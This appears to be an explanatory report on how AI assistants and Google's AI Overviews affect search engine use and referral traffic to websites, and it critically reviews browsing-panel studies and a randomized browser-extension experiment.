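# The shift from search engines and question-and-answer sites to AI assistants, and its effect on information sources

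## How search engines, question-and-answer sites and AI assistants deliver answers

An AI assistant is a chat program built on a large language model, a system that learns patterns from vast amounts of text and uses them to produce new text. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are the best known. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, people have asked assistants many questions they would once have typed into a search engine or posted on a public website, and Google now shows AI-written answers on some of its results pages. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT's search volume had reached one-fifth of Google's. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) repeat that figure in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* but caution that OpenAI counts only requests that trigger a web search, which excludes every question ChatGPT answers without one.

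The change matters to source sites, the websites whose content AI systems train on or retrieve. Newspapers, encyclopedias and programming forums have long depended on visitors from search engines. People disagree about how many of these visitors have stopped coming and how much of the loss is due to AI, partly because they often measure different things.

### One question, three routes

Suppose a beginner's Python program stops with the message "list index out of range". The code refers to item 9 of a nine-item list. The beginner does not know that Python numbers items from zero, which makes the last one item 8.

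The beginner might paste the message into Google, which does most of the work behind its reply before the query arrives. Google's own guide to its search engine describes three stages. First, a crawler, which is a program that copies web pages, follows links from known pages to new ones, because no central register of web pages exists. Google then analyses each page, groups near-duplicates, picks one page to represent the group, and may store the result in its index. When a query arrives, Google matches it against the index and ranks the pages using hundreds of factors. This is conventional search. It returns a ranked list of links, and the explanation is on somebody else's website. If the beginner opens it, the site gains a referral, a visit that comes from a link in a search engine or assistant. If the beginner opens nothing, perhaps because a line of preview text was enough, the search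 is called a zero-click search.

A second possibility is to post the code on Stack Overflow, the largest question-and-answer site for programmers, and wait. A stranger may point out within minutes that Python counts from zero, or nobody may reply at all. Other users vote the answer up or down, and the thread stays online where anyone can read it, Google's crawler included. The forum therefore keeps the search engine supplied: the next thousand people who paste the same message into Google can land on that one thread. By June 2023 Stack Overflow had accumulated 58 million questions and answers, by the count of del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023), in *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*

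Or the beginner can paste the message and the code into ChatGPT. The reply takes seconds, refers to the beginner's own code, and allows follow-up questions that the beginner might be embarrassed to ask in public. For the beginner, this may well be the best of the three. However, the exchange is not public, so the next person with the same error cannot look it up. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues stress that conversations with ChatGPT belong to OpenAI, which can learn from them while its competitors and the public cannot.

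### Training and retrieval

An assistant can draw on information about Python's numbering in two ways. The first is training, in which the developer adjusts a model's internal numbers before release until it predicts a vast collection of text well, including text such as Stack Overflow threads. The trained model consists of those numbers rather than the original pages, so there is usually no way to trace an explanation to a particular thread or link to it. Training data also end at some date, so training gives the model no information about anything later.

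The other way an AI assistant can answer is by retrieval, also known as grounding. When a question arrives, the system searches the web, fetches pages and feeds their text to the model, which writes an answer from them. This process, called AI search, can answer questions about the previous day's news and show links to the pages it used.

OpenAI runs separate crawlers for training and search. GPTBot collects pages that may go into training, and OAI-SearchBot collects pages that may appear in ChatGPT's search answers. A site owner can admit one and refuse the other in robots.txt, the file in which a website states what crawlers may copy. ChatGPT-User opens pages when needed to answer a user's question, and OpenAI warns that robots.txt rules may not apply to these visits because a person triggers them. Google has separated training and search less clearly. Britain's Competition and Markets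 Authority (CMA) objected that publishers had too little choice over whether pages they opened to Google's search crawler also fed its AI products. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) ordered Google to offer controls covering both training and grounding.

An AI assistant can turn a user's question into several search queries. *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page, gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target a protein, CCR8. ChatGPT might first send a search partner the query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and, after the first results come back, a narrower one that names a drug and a conference. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined conversation logs donated by 613 users of four assistants. When ChatGPT searched, it sent about three queries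 per prompt and got back about 43 web addresses. It cited only 13% of the addresses it retrieved, so a page can turn up in a search without being linked in the answer.

Users do not always follow the links they are given. Shi and colleagues studied the desktop browsing records of a panel of American households between October 2024 and July 2025, and found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to at least one referral, against 31.1% of Google queries. The units differ, since one session can contain many questions, and some sessions involved no retrieval. Still, the comparison describes what websites get from each service as people use it.

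An assistant with web access may answer without searching. OpenAI's *Web search*, a guide for software developers, explains that whether the model runs a search depends on the prompt. A question about the error "list index out of range" hardly requires a search, because many web pages already explain it and the explanation does not go out of date.

Models differ widely in how often they search. Amani and colleagues gave the same 1,000 prompts to several models; GPT-5.3 searched on 140 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. Part of the gap may come from the instructions that companies give their models. When the researchers gave OpenAI's o4-mini the search instructions written for GPT-5.3, it searched on 478 prompts instead of 634, still far more than GPT-5.3.

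They also had a language model grade the answers out of five for factual accuracy. On the prompts where GPT-5.3 searched, it scored 3.50, compared with 2.81 when the researchers switched search off. On the prompts where it had not searched, it scored 3.97. Amani and colleagues take this as a sign that models are good at recognising when they don't need to search, which seems a little generous. Those prompts may have been easier, and the researchers never forced a search on them to see whether the score would rise. For Claude, which searched on most prompts, searching slightly lowered factual accuracy, from 3.41 to 3.29. The grader was also imprecise, and came within one point of human graders only 67–77% of the time.

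Training alone is often not enough for AI assistants to answer questions about recent news. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested assistants over 14 days with five-option questions about current events in the United States and Canada. They answered 89–97% correctly with search on and 51–61% with it off. Random guessing would give 20%, but some of the correct answers without search were probably inferred from the options or guessed by luck.

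### Copies in exchange for visits

*When Search Eats the Web* (Peyronnet, 2026) describes an implicit contract between publishers and search engines. The publisher lets the search engine copy its content, the search engine sends readers, and the publisher makes money from their visits. A site could block Google's crawler, but it would then disappear from the results, and few sites wanted that. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) recounts that sites paid specialists to raise their ranking, because a higher place meant more visits and so more advertising income or sales.

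Visitors brought sites more than money. Some newspaper visitors became subscribers. Some readers of Wikipedia, the encyclopedia written by volunteers, corrected a mistake and became editors. A programmer who came to Stack Overflow from Google with a problem might stay to solve someone else's. Sites like Wikipedia and Stack Overflow got their content from their visitors.

The arrangement lasted because a list of links is of little use to someone who never opens any. An AI system still relies on source pages, or relied on them during training, but a reader who gets its answer may not need to visit them.

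### Four things "displacement" can mean

People who say AI is displacing the web may mean that users run fewer searches, click fewer links per search, or ask fewer questions in public, or that sites publish less new material. Any of these can happen without the others.

The number of searches and the number of visits websites get from them can change independently. Suppose people run 100 Google searches and 40 end in a click. If 20 of the searches that didn't lead to a click, such as spelling checks and unit conversions, move to an assistant, Google searches fall by a fifth. Websites still receive 40 visits, and clicks per search rise from 0.40 to 0.50. Suppose instead that all 100 searches stay with Google, but it answers more of them on its own page and only 25 end in a click. Websites then lose more than a third of their visits.

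The number of new public questions can dwindle while readership holds steady. Beginners may keep reading an old Stack Overflow thread about list numbering for years, while a programmer with an error that no thread covers yet takes it to an assistant. A count of the site's visitors would not show the decline in new questions.

Whether lost clicks lead to less new material depends on how the material is funded. In Peyronnet's model, a search engine keeps a fraction *e* of the value of each page and sends the rest back as visits. A publisher of quality θ, on a scale from 0 to 1, earns *r*(1 − *e*)θ by staying open to the crawler. By blocking it and relying on subscriptions or licences, the publisher earns ωθ − κ, where κ is the fixed cost of operating independently. With the invented values *r* = 10, ω = 6 and κ = 1, no publisher gains by blocking the crawler until the engine keeps half the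 value. At *e* = 0.6, an open publisher earns 4θ and a closed one 6θ − 1, so every publisher with quality above 0.5 blocks the crawler. Those who stay open also earn less and so produce less. Past a further threshold, old pages lose their value faster than new ones replace it, and the open web shrinks towards nothing.

The model shows that lost visits could do this, but it doesn't estimate whether they have. It also assumes that revenue from visits pays for new content, which fits newspapers much better than Wikipedia, where volunteers write the articles.

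Distinguishing these meanings resolves some apparent contradictions. *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both* (Southern, 2026) reports a finding by the web-measurement firm Similarweb that 95% of ChatGPT users still use Google, alongside other research showing fewer searches and fewer clicks. Both can be true, because someone who has gone from 30 Google searches a week to 20 is still a Google user.

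### Substitutes, complements and the problem of cause

An AI assistant is a substitute for another service if it reduces use of that service, as when a private answer replaces a forum post, and a complement if it increases use, as when an assistant mentions an unfamiliar software library and a beginner looks it up on Google. People may use two services together in either case. *The New Shape of Search* (2026), which tracked browsing in the United States and Great Britain, found a search in roughly 42–47% of the browsing sessions that included an assistant, depending on what counts as a search. The assistant may have prompted those searches, or they may be what remains of a larger number. The relation can also change over time. In the households that Shi and colleagues followed, conventional searches rose during the first four weeks of regular ChatGPT use and later fell below their old level.

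To separate the effect of AI from everything else that was going on, most studies of the subject rely on difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. Imagine two forums, one for programming, where assistants are useful, and one for mathematics, at a time when assistants were still bad at it. The weekly posts, all invented, are these:

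| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming forum | 1,000 | 700 | −300 |
| Mathematics forum | 500 | 450 | −50 |

ChatGPT probably did not cause all 300 of the programming forum's lost posts. The mathematics forum lost 50 posts for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT, and those reasons probably affected the programming forum too. The estimated effect of ChatGPT is therefore the difference between the two changes, (700 − 1,000) − (450 − 500) = −250 posts.

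The estimate depends on how the common cause affects forums of different sizes. The mathematics forum is half the size of the programming forum, and it shrank by 10%. If the common cause shrinks both forums by the same proportion, the programming forum would have fallen to 900 posts without ChatGPT, and the shortfall is 200 posts, or 22%. Researchers often prefer this proportional version when the sites they compare differ greatly in size, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues in effect use it.

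Both versions assume that without ChatGPT the two forums would have moved in parallel. Nobody can check this directly, but researchers can check whether the forums did so earlier. For example, if the programming forum had already dropped from 1,100 to 1,000 posts in the previous period while the mathematics forum stayed at 500, it was losing 100 posts per period relative to the mathematics forum before ChatGPT existed. Only 150 of the 250-post difference would then be new.

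Activity on Stack Overflow was falling years before ChatGPT was released. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that weekly posts fell from about 110,000 in 2016 to about 60,000 in 2022. A chart starting in November 2022 would make this older decline look like an effect of ChatGPT, so their calculation allows each site its own long-run trend. Holidays also affect posting, and because ChatGPT was released a few weeks before Christmas, some of the change after its release may be seasonal.

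Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with its Russian-language version, a Chinese programming forum and two mathematics sites. They used the Russian and Chinese sites because OpenAI did not officially offer ChatGPT in those countries, but some people there used it anyway through software that disguises their location, which would make the estimated effect too small. Russia's invasion of Ukraine also shows up in the data, and a shock like that can hide an effect of AI or be mistaken for one if it affects a comparison site more than Stack Overflow. Mathematics sites have become a worse comparison each year as assistants have become good at mathematics.

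Another difficulty is that people choose when to start using an assistant. Somebody who begins a job hunt or a new project may start using ChatGPT and search Google more in the same week, then search less once the project ends, without ChatGPT causing either change. Shi and colleagues therefore added a test based on a date that users did not choose. On 5 February 2025, OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account, and the researchers compared 945 households that already used ChatGPT without an account with 429 that had used Google's Gemini instead.

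## ChatGPT and the use of search engines

On 28 October 2026 Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet, said that the number of Google searches was growing at its fastest yearly rate in five years. Less than a week later Adam Fry, who leads the consumer version of ChatGPT at OpenAI, said that ChatGPT's search-like queries numbered about a fifth of Google's. The two claims are hard to reconcile, because one would expect ChatGPT to have taken some of those queries from Google.

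### What each company counts

Pichai gave a growth rate and Fry gave a ratio, so both can be right. Suppose Google handled 100 searches last year and ChatGPT 8, and this year they handle 110 and 22. Google has grown by 10%, perhaps its fastest growth in years, and ChatGPT handles a fifth as many searches as Google. Without ChatGPT, Google might have reached 115, or only 105 if some of its searches came from questions raised in chats. The companies' figures don't show whether ChatGPT has increased or reduced Google searches.

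Fry counted a search "every time you ask a question and go search the web" and mentioned people, places, finance and health as common subjects, in an interview quoted by Schwartz (2026) in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*. The Free Press Journal noted in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* that OpenAI did not explain how it had made the comparison with Google.

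Whether Fry's ratio is plausible depends on what OpenAI counts as a search. Google handles about 14 billion searches a day, according to Search Engine Land's *Google is still 210x bigger than ChatGPT in search*, and a fifth of that is 2.8 billion. ChatGPT received 2.5 billion prompts of every kind per day in July 2025, when it had about 700 million weekly users. It now has 1.2 billion. If each user sends as many prompts as before, the daily total is about 4.3 billion, and two-thirds of them would have to trigger a web search to reach 2.8 billion. That seems high, given that GPT-5.3 searched on only 14% of the prompts in the test by Amani and colleagues. However, ChatGPT sends about three queries to search engines for each prompt on which it searches, so if OpenAI counted those queries, a web search on 22% of prompts would be enough. Fry's wording suggests that OpenAI counts questions. If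 so, people must be sending many more prompts each than they did in 2025, or ChatGPT must be searching on a far larger share of prompts than it did in the test.

Outside estimates of ChatGPT's search volume relative to Google's vary widely. In 2025 Rand Fishkin of SparkToro, an audience-research firm, estimated that ChatGPT handled 66 million search-like prompts a day, about one for every 210 Google searches. Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing software, put ChatGPT's volume at 4% of Google's when it counted only requests for things like facts, products and recipes, 9% when it added requests for advice, and 12% when it counted everything people have traditionally typed into Google. The trend is upward under any of these definitions. According to Tech Digest, OpenAI's economists and the Harvard economist David Deming studied 1.5 million conversations and found that the information-seeking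 share rose from 14% to 24% in the year to July 2025.

Alphabet's claim is even vaguer. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Alphabet says AI investments push Search query growth to fastest pace*, points out that Pichai gave neither the growth rate nor the total number of searches. Alphabet also did not say how much of the growth came from AI Mode, Google's conversational search interface, in which AI writes the whole response. A question and two follow-ups may count as three searches, when one search with a good page of links would have been enough. Queries in AI Mode are also about three times longer than traditional searches, according to Kanchwala, in *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*. Alphabet was already crediting AI with faster query growth in its *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025), and said the effect was stronger among younger people.

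Revenue from Google Search and related products rose 12% in the third quarter of 2026, to $63.35 billion (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). It had grown 19% in the first quarter (Pichai, *Q1 2026 earnings call*, 2026) and 17% in the second (Pichai, *Q2 2026 earnings call*, 2026). Alphabet's quarterly filing shows that users clicked on 8% more ads than a year earlier and advertisers paid 4% more per click, which together account for the 12% growth (Rijo, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, 2026). Over the first nine months, clicks rose 11%.

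Growth in ad clicks slowed in the same quarter that, according to Pichai, growth in queries reached a five-year high. The most likely explanation is that the additional queries, many of them presumably in AI Mode, lead to fewer ad clicks than traditional queries and so earn Google less. The filing doesn't prove this, partly because its count of ad clicks also includes Gmail, Google Maps and the Play app store. But it suggests that rising query numbers are a poor measure of how much people use Google the way they used to, and they certainly don't measure how often people leave Google for another website.

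### What websites receive from ChatGPT

Records of what individual households do are better suited to that question. Shi and colleagues studied desktop records from Comscore, which tracks the browsing of a large panel of people with their consent. The records include 61.7 million Google queries and 409,133 ChatGPT sessions, a ratio of about 150 to one. Queries and sessions are different units, and the figures predate Fry's claim by more than a year, but they show that ChatGPT was still used much less than Google on household desktops in mid-2025. About one household used ChatGPT for every five that used Google.

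Shi and colleagues call the share of sessions or queries that lead to a referral the referral incidence. Overall, it was 5.4% for ChatGPT and 31.1% for Google. ChatGPT's rate rose from about 2.6% to a peak near 6.7% over the ten months of the data, while OpenAI was opening web search to more of its users. In that time, three-quarters of the households that used ChatGPT never followed a recorded link from it to another site, compared with fewer than one in ten households that used Google.

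Shi and colleagues tested whether the gap comes from the kind of people who use ChatGPT or from what they use it for. When they compared the two services within the same household, allowing for differences between weeks, they still found a gap of 29 percentage points. They could not see what people typed, so they inferred the task from the other websites a household visited in the fifteen minutes before and after. The gap hardly changed when they compared sessions and queries that took place amid similar browsing. ChatGPT's referral rate did vary by task. It was 13.6% for sessions amid visits to programming sites and almost as high for academic research. Sessions amid browsing of reference sites were among the least likely to lead to a referral, although people use ChatGPT relatively often in that setting.

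The gap looks smaller when calculated from the paper's total visits. ChatGPT sessions produced 168,111 visits to other websites, or 0.41 per session, compared with 0.51 per Google query. The 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions that led to a website must therefore have produced about 7.6 visits each on average, against 1.6 for a Google query that led to any. That many visits is plausible for someone using ChatGPT to research a subject. Because a session can cover many questions, ChatGPT probably still sends far fewer visitors per question than Google. But the traffic a website loses when a person moves to ChatGPT depends on how many Google queries one session replaces, which the 5.4% figure doesn't measure.

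ChatGPT also sends visitors to a different mix of sites than Google does. Larger shares of its referrals go to reference sites (13.1 percentage points more), online software tools (8.8), academic research (5.4) and programming sites (4.7), while the share for social media is 15.7 points smaller. The largest difference is for sites that depend on advertising, whose share is 27.5 points smaller, while non-profit and subscription sites do relatively well. This is bad news for the publishers in Peyronnet's model, who depend on visits from a search engine.

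The European Commission now classes ChatGPT as a search engine, but in these data Google sent 187 times as many visits. A site whose share of ChatGPT's referrals was five times its share of Google's would still have received about 37 visits from Google for each one from ChatGPT, and a modest drop in Google searches could reduce its visits by more than ChatGPT added.

Shi and colleagues found that ChatGPT spreads its referrals over more and smaller sites than Google does, which is one mildly encouraging result for small websites. On an index of concentration that is zero when all sites get equal shares and one when a single site gets everything, Google scored 0.0191 and ChatGPT 0.0055. Large sites such as Reddit, Amazon and TikTok take a larger share of Google's referrals than of ChatGPT's.

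Individual ChatGPT users don't necessarily explore more widely, however. Among households that followed at least ten links from each service in a week, the links followed from ChatGPT were more concentrated on a few sites (0.130 against 0.077). Apparently people tend to return to the same few sites, but those sites differ from person to person.

### Searches after adoption

ChatGPT may send visitors to websites directly, but it may also reduce their traffic by reducing the number of Google searches. To measure this, Shi and colleagues started with 45,386 households that were in the panel throughout and identified those that started using ChatGPT during the period. They counted a household as an adopter from the first of at least three consecutive weeks in which it used ChatGPT, a rule from earlier work by Padilla and colleagues. Of these adopters, 1,008 had enough earlier history to study.

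The study compares households that had adopted ChatGPT with households that adopted it later. For example, if one household adopted it in January and another in May, the second household's searches between those months indicate what the first household's might have looked like without ChatGPT. This is fairer than a comparison with people who never use ChatGPT, because both households are the kind that ends up using it. The study repeated the comparison for each week's adopters and averaged the results. It counted searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo, of which these households made 35.3 a week before adoption.

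| Weeks since adoption | Change in searches per week | Change relative to 35.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | +8.8 | +25% |
| 4–19 | −5.7 | −16% |
| 20–30 | −13.8 | −39% |

The 39% fall is the paper's most striking result, but it is shaky. With the margin of error, the fall could be anywhere from about 13% to 65%. The result also seems to rest almost entirely on the 366 households that adopted before 5 February 2025, since the estimate for these households alone is nearly identical to the estimate for all adopters. And the comparison group shrinks over the follow-up as more households adopt, so it is smallest when the estimated effect is largest.

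The 642 households that adopted ChatGPT from 5 February 2025 onwards, when anybody could use its web search without an account, cut their searches sooner than earlier adopters. In weeks 4 to 19 they made 14.8 fewer searches a week, while the earlier adopters had barely changed. This could be because web search lets ChatGPT replace Google, or because later adopters differed from earlier ones in other ways. Shi and colleagues found signs that the two groups were already diverging before adoption, and they treat their direct comparison of the groups as exploratory.

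The deeper problem is that households choose when to adopt ChatGPT, for instance at the start of a job hunt. That would explain the early rise in searches well, but the later fall less well, because searches should return to their old level after the job hunt, not fall below it. For this to produce a 39% fall, households must already have been searching more than usual in the week before adoption, or something else must have changed, such as a move from desktop to phone. Shi and colleagues found no detectable difference in trend before adoption, which makes the first possibility less likely but doesn't rule it out.

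### A date that users did not choose

The second design avoids the problem of timing because OpenAI set the date, 5 February. The researchers followed the 945 households that already used ChatGPT without an account and the 429 Gemini households, which had never used ChatGPT, from 18 weeks before the change to 25 weeks after.

Shi and colleagues found that ChatGPT use rose by 0.117 sessions per household per week. The change in conventional searches was 0.00, with a margin of error of about 3.7 searches a week either way. The July 2026 version of their paper had reported a 9.4% fall, which many people quoted. The November version replaces that figure and reports no detectable overall change among existing users.

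They do find a fall of 3.7 searches a week, or 35.8%, among the half of households that had made fewer than about 18.5 searches a week. The estimate for heavier searchers was a rise of 2.9 a week, too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The difference between the two halves is statistically significant, though not by a wide margin (*p* = 0.038).

The fall in searches is too large for new ChatGPT sessions alone to explain. The lighter searchers added only 0.109 sessions a week, or about one every nine weeks, so each new session would have had to replace 34 searches. More plausibly, web search improved the chats that people were already having. Someone who used to ask ChatGPT about a product and then check the price on Google could now skip the second step. Some of the additional use may also have happened on phones, which Comscore's desktop data do not cover. It is equally possible that the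 estimate is partly noise, and data from another group of households would help to decide.

The researchers looked for the reason in what people search for. Before the change, lighter searchers used search engines relatively often to reach online tools and single-brand shops, and less often to reach social media. After it, referrals from conventional search to online tools fell by about 46% across the whole sample, and those to brand sites by about 27%. Referrals to social media did not detectably change. This makes sense because ChatGPT can solve an equation that would otherwise have taken someone to Microsoft's online maths solver, but it can't replace watching a YouTube video. Both declines were only weakly significant, and with a different statistical method, none of the category estimates was distinguishable from zero.

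The comparison group is also a weakness. Gemini users were chosen because they had also taken up an AI assistant, which controls for interest in AI. But if Gemini replaced some Google searches in the comparison households, the difference between the groups would understate ChatGPT's effect.

The zero and the 39% measure different things. The 39% comes from following people as they start using ChatGPT, and the zero from following people who already used it and then got one more feature. ChatGPT could have changed the second group's search habits long before February 2025, and the 39% could mostly reflect who adopts ChatGPT and when. The second design is better for judging cause, though the first better shows what ChatGPT users do over time.

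### Why earlier studies disagree

Two other research teams used Comscore data to study the same question and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Padilla and colleagues studied people who took up assistants in 2022 and 2023 and found that their use of conventional search gradually declined after they did so. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) analysed browsing from 2019 to 2024 and found that search rose briefly around the time people adopted assistants, while the number of different websites they visited rose and stayed higher. It concluded that assistants can complement search.

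Gholami and colleagues also looked more closely at 308 Chrome users, whom they began recruiting in May 2025 and paid up to $245 each to install software that recorded their browsing for three months. Among participants who used AI assistants, only about 8% of browsing sessions included one. People visited an average of 20.8 websites in sessions with both an assistant and a search engine, compared with 17.1 in sessions with only a search engine and about 6 in those with only an assistant. When people switched from one to the other and did not switch back during the session, 60% of the switches were from search to the assistant.

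The studies disagree partly because they follow people for different lengths of time. Shi and colleagues found that searches rose for four weeks and then fell. A study focused on the weeks around adoption will find the rise, as Gholami and colleagues did, and a longer study will find the decline. But study length cannot fully explain the disagreement, because Gholami and colleagues describe the rise as temporary and report no fall below the old level.

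Improvements in the product cannot explain the difference between the two studies either. Assistants became much better between 2022 and 2024, so if quality alone determined substitution, the later study should have found more of it than the earlier one, but it found less. Neither study provides much evidence about web search in ChatGPT, because OpenAI did not release it to subscribers until 31 October 2024, or to free users with an account until that December.

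Differences between households might explain why the two studies disagree. If light searchers replace Google with ChatGPT and heavy searchers do not, a sample with more heavy searchers will show little decline, even if each group responds the same way in both studies. An easy test would be to split the households from 2022 to 2024 by how much they searched before adoption and check whether the decline is again confined to the lighter half. For now, this explanation is a guess based on a single subgroup result.

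Self-selection probably matters more, and it affects the two studies differently. Someone who starts a new project might adopt an assistant, search more and visit more websites because of the project. This could produce everything Gholami and colleagues found about adoption, even if the assistant had no effect. Their comparison of browsing sessions has the same problem, because sessions that combine an assistant with a search engine last longer than the rest, and a long, difficult task takes a person to many websites with or without an assistant. A lasting rise in websites visited is harder to explain by a short project, but a larger change, such as starting a degree, might lead people to browse more for years. In the study by Padilla and colleagues, people may have adopted an assistant when their need for information was unusually high, in which case their searching would have fallen anyway.

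Studies also disagree about referrals. Gholami and colleagues write that assistants and search engines send people to other websites at comparable rates, which seems impossible to reconcile with Shi and colleagues' figures of 5.4% and 31.1%. The explanation is probably that Gholami and colleagues looked at the browsing that followed a prompt, while Shi and colleagues counted visits that came through a link. If someone asks ChatGPT about hotels in Lisbon, reads about one and types its address into the browser, only the first method counts the visit. This broader measure has some appeal for a website that wants to know whether ChatGPT helps or harms it, but it also includes visits unrelated to the prompt.

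The evidence suggests that ChatGPT replaces a modest amount of search engine use. People who start using ChatGPT seem to search more for a few weeks, and some of them, probably those who used Google mainly for quick tasks, later search less. The size of this decline is uncertain because the large estimates come from the study designs most exposed to self-selection. The evidence that people visit more websites after adopting ChatGPT is no stronger, for the same reason.

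### What desktop panels miss

Most of this evidence comes from desktop computers, and many people use assistants mainly on their phones. Graphite, a marketing firm, added mobile sessions to website visits for five assistants and compared the total with visits to six search engines. It estimated that AI use in the United States was 34% of search use. That is very different from the ratio of 150 to one in the Comscore data, but the two are hard to compare. Graphite's figure covers four other assistants besides ChatGPT, and its sessions include writing and chatting that people would not have used Google for. The evidence also has a gap around voice use. OpenAI says that 250 million people a week now talk to ChatGPT aloud, according to a summary of Fry's remarks that Schwartz reproduces.

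If people do quick look-ups on their phones and longer work on desktops, a desktop panel will miss much of the substitution, because quick look-ups are the searches an assistant replaces most easily. The panel can also overstate substitution when a household moves its searching from laptop to phone. The household appears to have stopped searching, and if it started using ChatGPT at about the same time, the drop will look like an effect of ChatGPT.

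Studies that cover only ChatGPT leave out a growing part of the market. In their data, a person who switches from ChatGPT to Gemini looks the same as one who stops using AI assistants. Fortune (2026) reports estimates by the data firm Apptopia that ChatGPT's share of the assistant app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, while Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.2% and that of Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, rose from 1.6% to 15.2%. Similarweb also recorded a clear gain in visits to Gemini's website in December 2025.

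The records of links are also incomplete. Comscore attributes a visit to ChatGPT or Google only when the browser passes on where the visitor came from, which it sometimes does not do. Shi and colleagues note that a session without a recorded referral may mean that the answer was good enough, that the user gave up, or that the user opened a website but the referral was not recorded. Websites lose a visit and the user benefits in the first case, but neither happens when the user gives up.

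The panel also counts every Google results page as a conventional search, so its data show no change in habits when a household reads the AI-written summary at the top and closes the tab.

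## Google's AI Overviews and clicks to websites

Someone who reads an AI Overview and closes the tab might not have visited a website anyway, so the loss to websites depends on what they would have done if the page had shown only links.

Google launched AI Overviews, a form of AI search that links to some of the pages it draws on, in the United States in May 2024 after a year of limited testing. Google says it shows an overview only when it would add to the ordinary results and when Google is confident of the quality, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026). The overview usually appears above all other results, and sometimes above the advertisements.

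### How often overviews appear

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, found AI Overviews on about 18% of 68,879 searches made by a panel of American adults in March 2025. The researchers work at the Pew Research Center, and press reports usually call their paper the Pew study. Less than a year later, Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recorded overviews on about 42% of searches by several hundred American desktop users. Differences between the two samples probably don't fully explain the increase.

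How often overviews appear depends heavily on what people search for. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* reports that in Agarwal and Sen's data, overviews appeared on 53% of informational searches, where someone wants an answer. They appeared on only 15% of navigational searches, where someone wants a particular website, and 6% of transactional searches, where someone wants to buy or do something. Since 71% of all searches were informational, these searches accounted for more than nine in ten overviews.

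This pattern may already be out of date. Ahrefs checked Google's American results for the names of 100 global brands every week from July to September 2026 and found that AI Overviews had spread to most of those searches, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Overviews Have Spread To Most Big-Brand Searches*. People who type a brand name into Google are often just looking for the brand's website.

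### An extension that hid the overviews

Comparing searches with and without an overview can mislead, because Google chooses which searches get one. A question about boiling an egg is likely to get an overview, but might get few clicks even without one. Agarwal, of the Indian School of Business, and Sen, of Carnegie Mellon University, avoided this problem by running an experiment in which they chose at random who saw overviews.

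The researchers recruited Americans in January 2026 through Prolific, a website that finds people for paid studies. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. Their browsing history had to include at least ten visits to Google and at least 25 different websites over the previous 20 days. Of the 3,710 people who began the screening, 1,065 ended up in the study, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. The researchers removed 19 people who worked as raters of Google's search results because they were not typical users.

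Each participant installed a browser extension that recorded searches and clicks for two weeks. It treated three randomly chosen groups differently:

- For 396 people, it changed nothing.
- For 374 people, it deleted any overview before the page appeared and moved the other results up to fill the gap.
- For 295 people, it sent every search to AI Mode.

More than 95% of people in the first two groups later said they had noticed no change or weren't sure. Pages loaded about equally fast in both groups, so slower loading would not have revealed the deletion.

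The extension recorded when Google had meant to show an overview, even if it then deleted it, so Agarwal and Sen could compare the same kinds of searches with and without one. They also compared the two groups on searches for which Google had planned no overview. The extension did nothing to those pages, so a large gap in clicks would have suggested that the groups differed in some other way. The rates were similar, at 0.63 clicks per search in the normal group and 0.66 in the group whose overviews were deleted.

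### Ten visits in every hundred searches

Agarwal and Sen published a draft in April 2026 and revised it in June. The revision barely changed the main results, which cover only searches where Google meant to show an overview:

| | April: overview visible | April: overview hidden | June: overview visible | June: overview hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks to websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
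| Zero-click searches | 72% | 54% | 73% | 54% |

In the June version, overviews reduced non-advertising clicks to websites by 39.8%, compared with 38% in the April version. They made zero-click searches 34.5% more common, compared with 33%. The share of searches with an overview was 41%, compared with 42%.

The 40% loss applies only to searches that show an overview, so websites lose a smaller share of all their visits from Google. In the April figures, Google shows an overview on 42 of every 100 searches, and each of those loses an average of 0.23 clicks, which makes about 10 lost visits. The other 58 searches produce about 37 visits either way. Websites therefore get about 52 visits instead of about 62, a loss of about 16%. The June figures also give a loss of about 10 visits.

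Overviews could still have made up for this if they led people to search more. Agarwal and Sen found no clear increase, but their estimate is imprecise. People who saw overviews made about 98 searches in two weeks, about five more than people who didn't, and the margin of error on that difference was about 17 either way. Clicks per person are better evidence because they account for any extra searching. On searches where Google planned an overview, people who saw the overviews made about 16 clicks in two weeks, and people who didn't made between 4 and 12 more.

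Clicks on advertisements did not change detectably. They were rare, at about one for every 50 searches with an overview, so the experiment could have missed a fairly large change.

The links inside overviews don't make up for many of the lost visits either. Radsch, who commented on the paper at a research seminar, estimates in *No Cure Without Evidence?* (2026) that they account for about 7% of clicks to websites on searches with an overview. Agarwal and Sen put the share at about 8% in a later article. That is two or three visits for every 100 such searches, and the 37 visits in the June figures already include them.

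After the two weeks, the researchers swapped the groups. Clicks rose for people who lost the overviews and fell for those who gained them. About 60% of participants kept the extension, Sen told Seufert in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*. Those who stayed may not be typical, but a difference between the groups would not easily explain the reversal.

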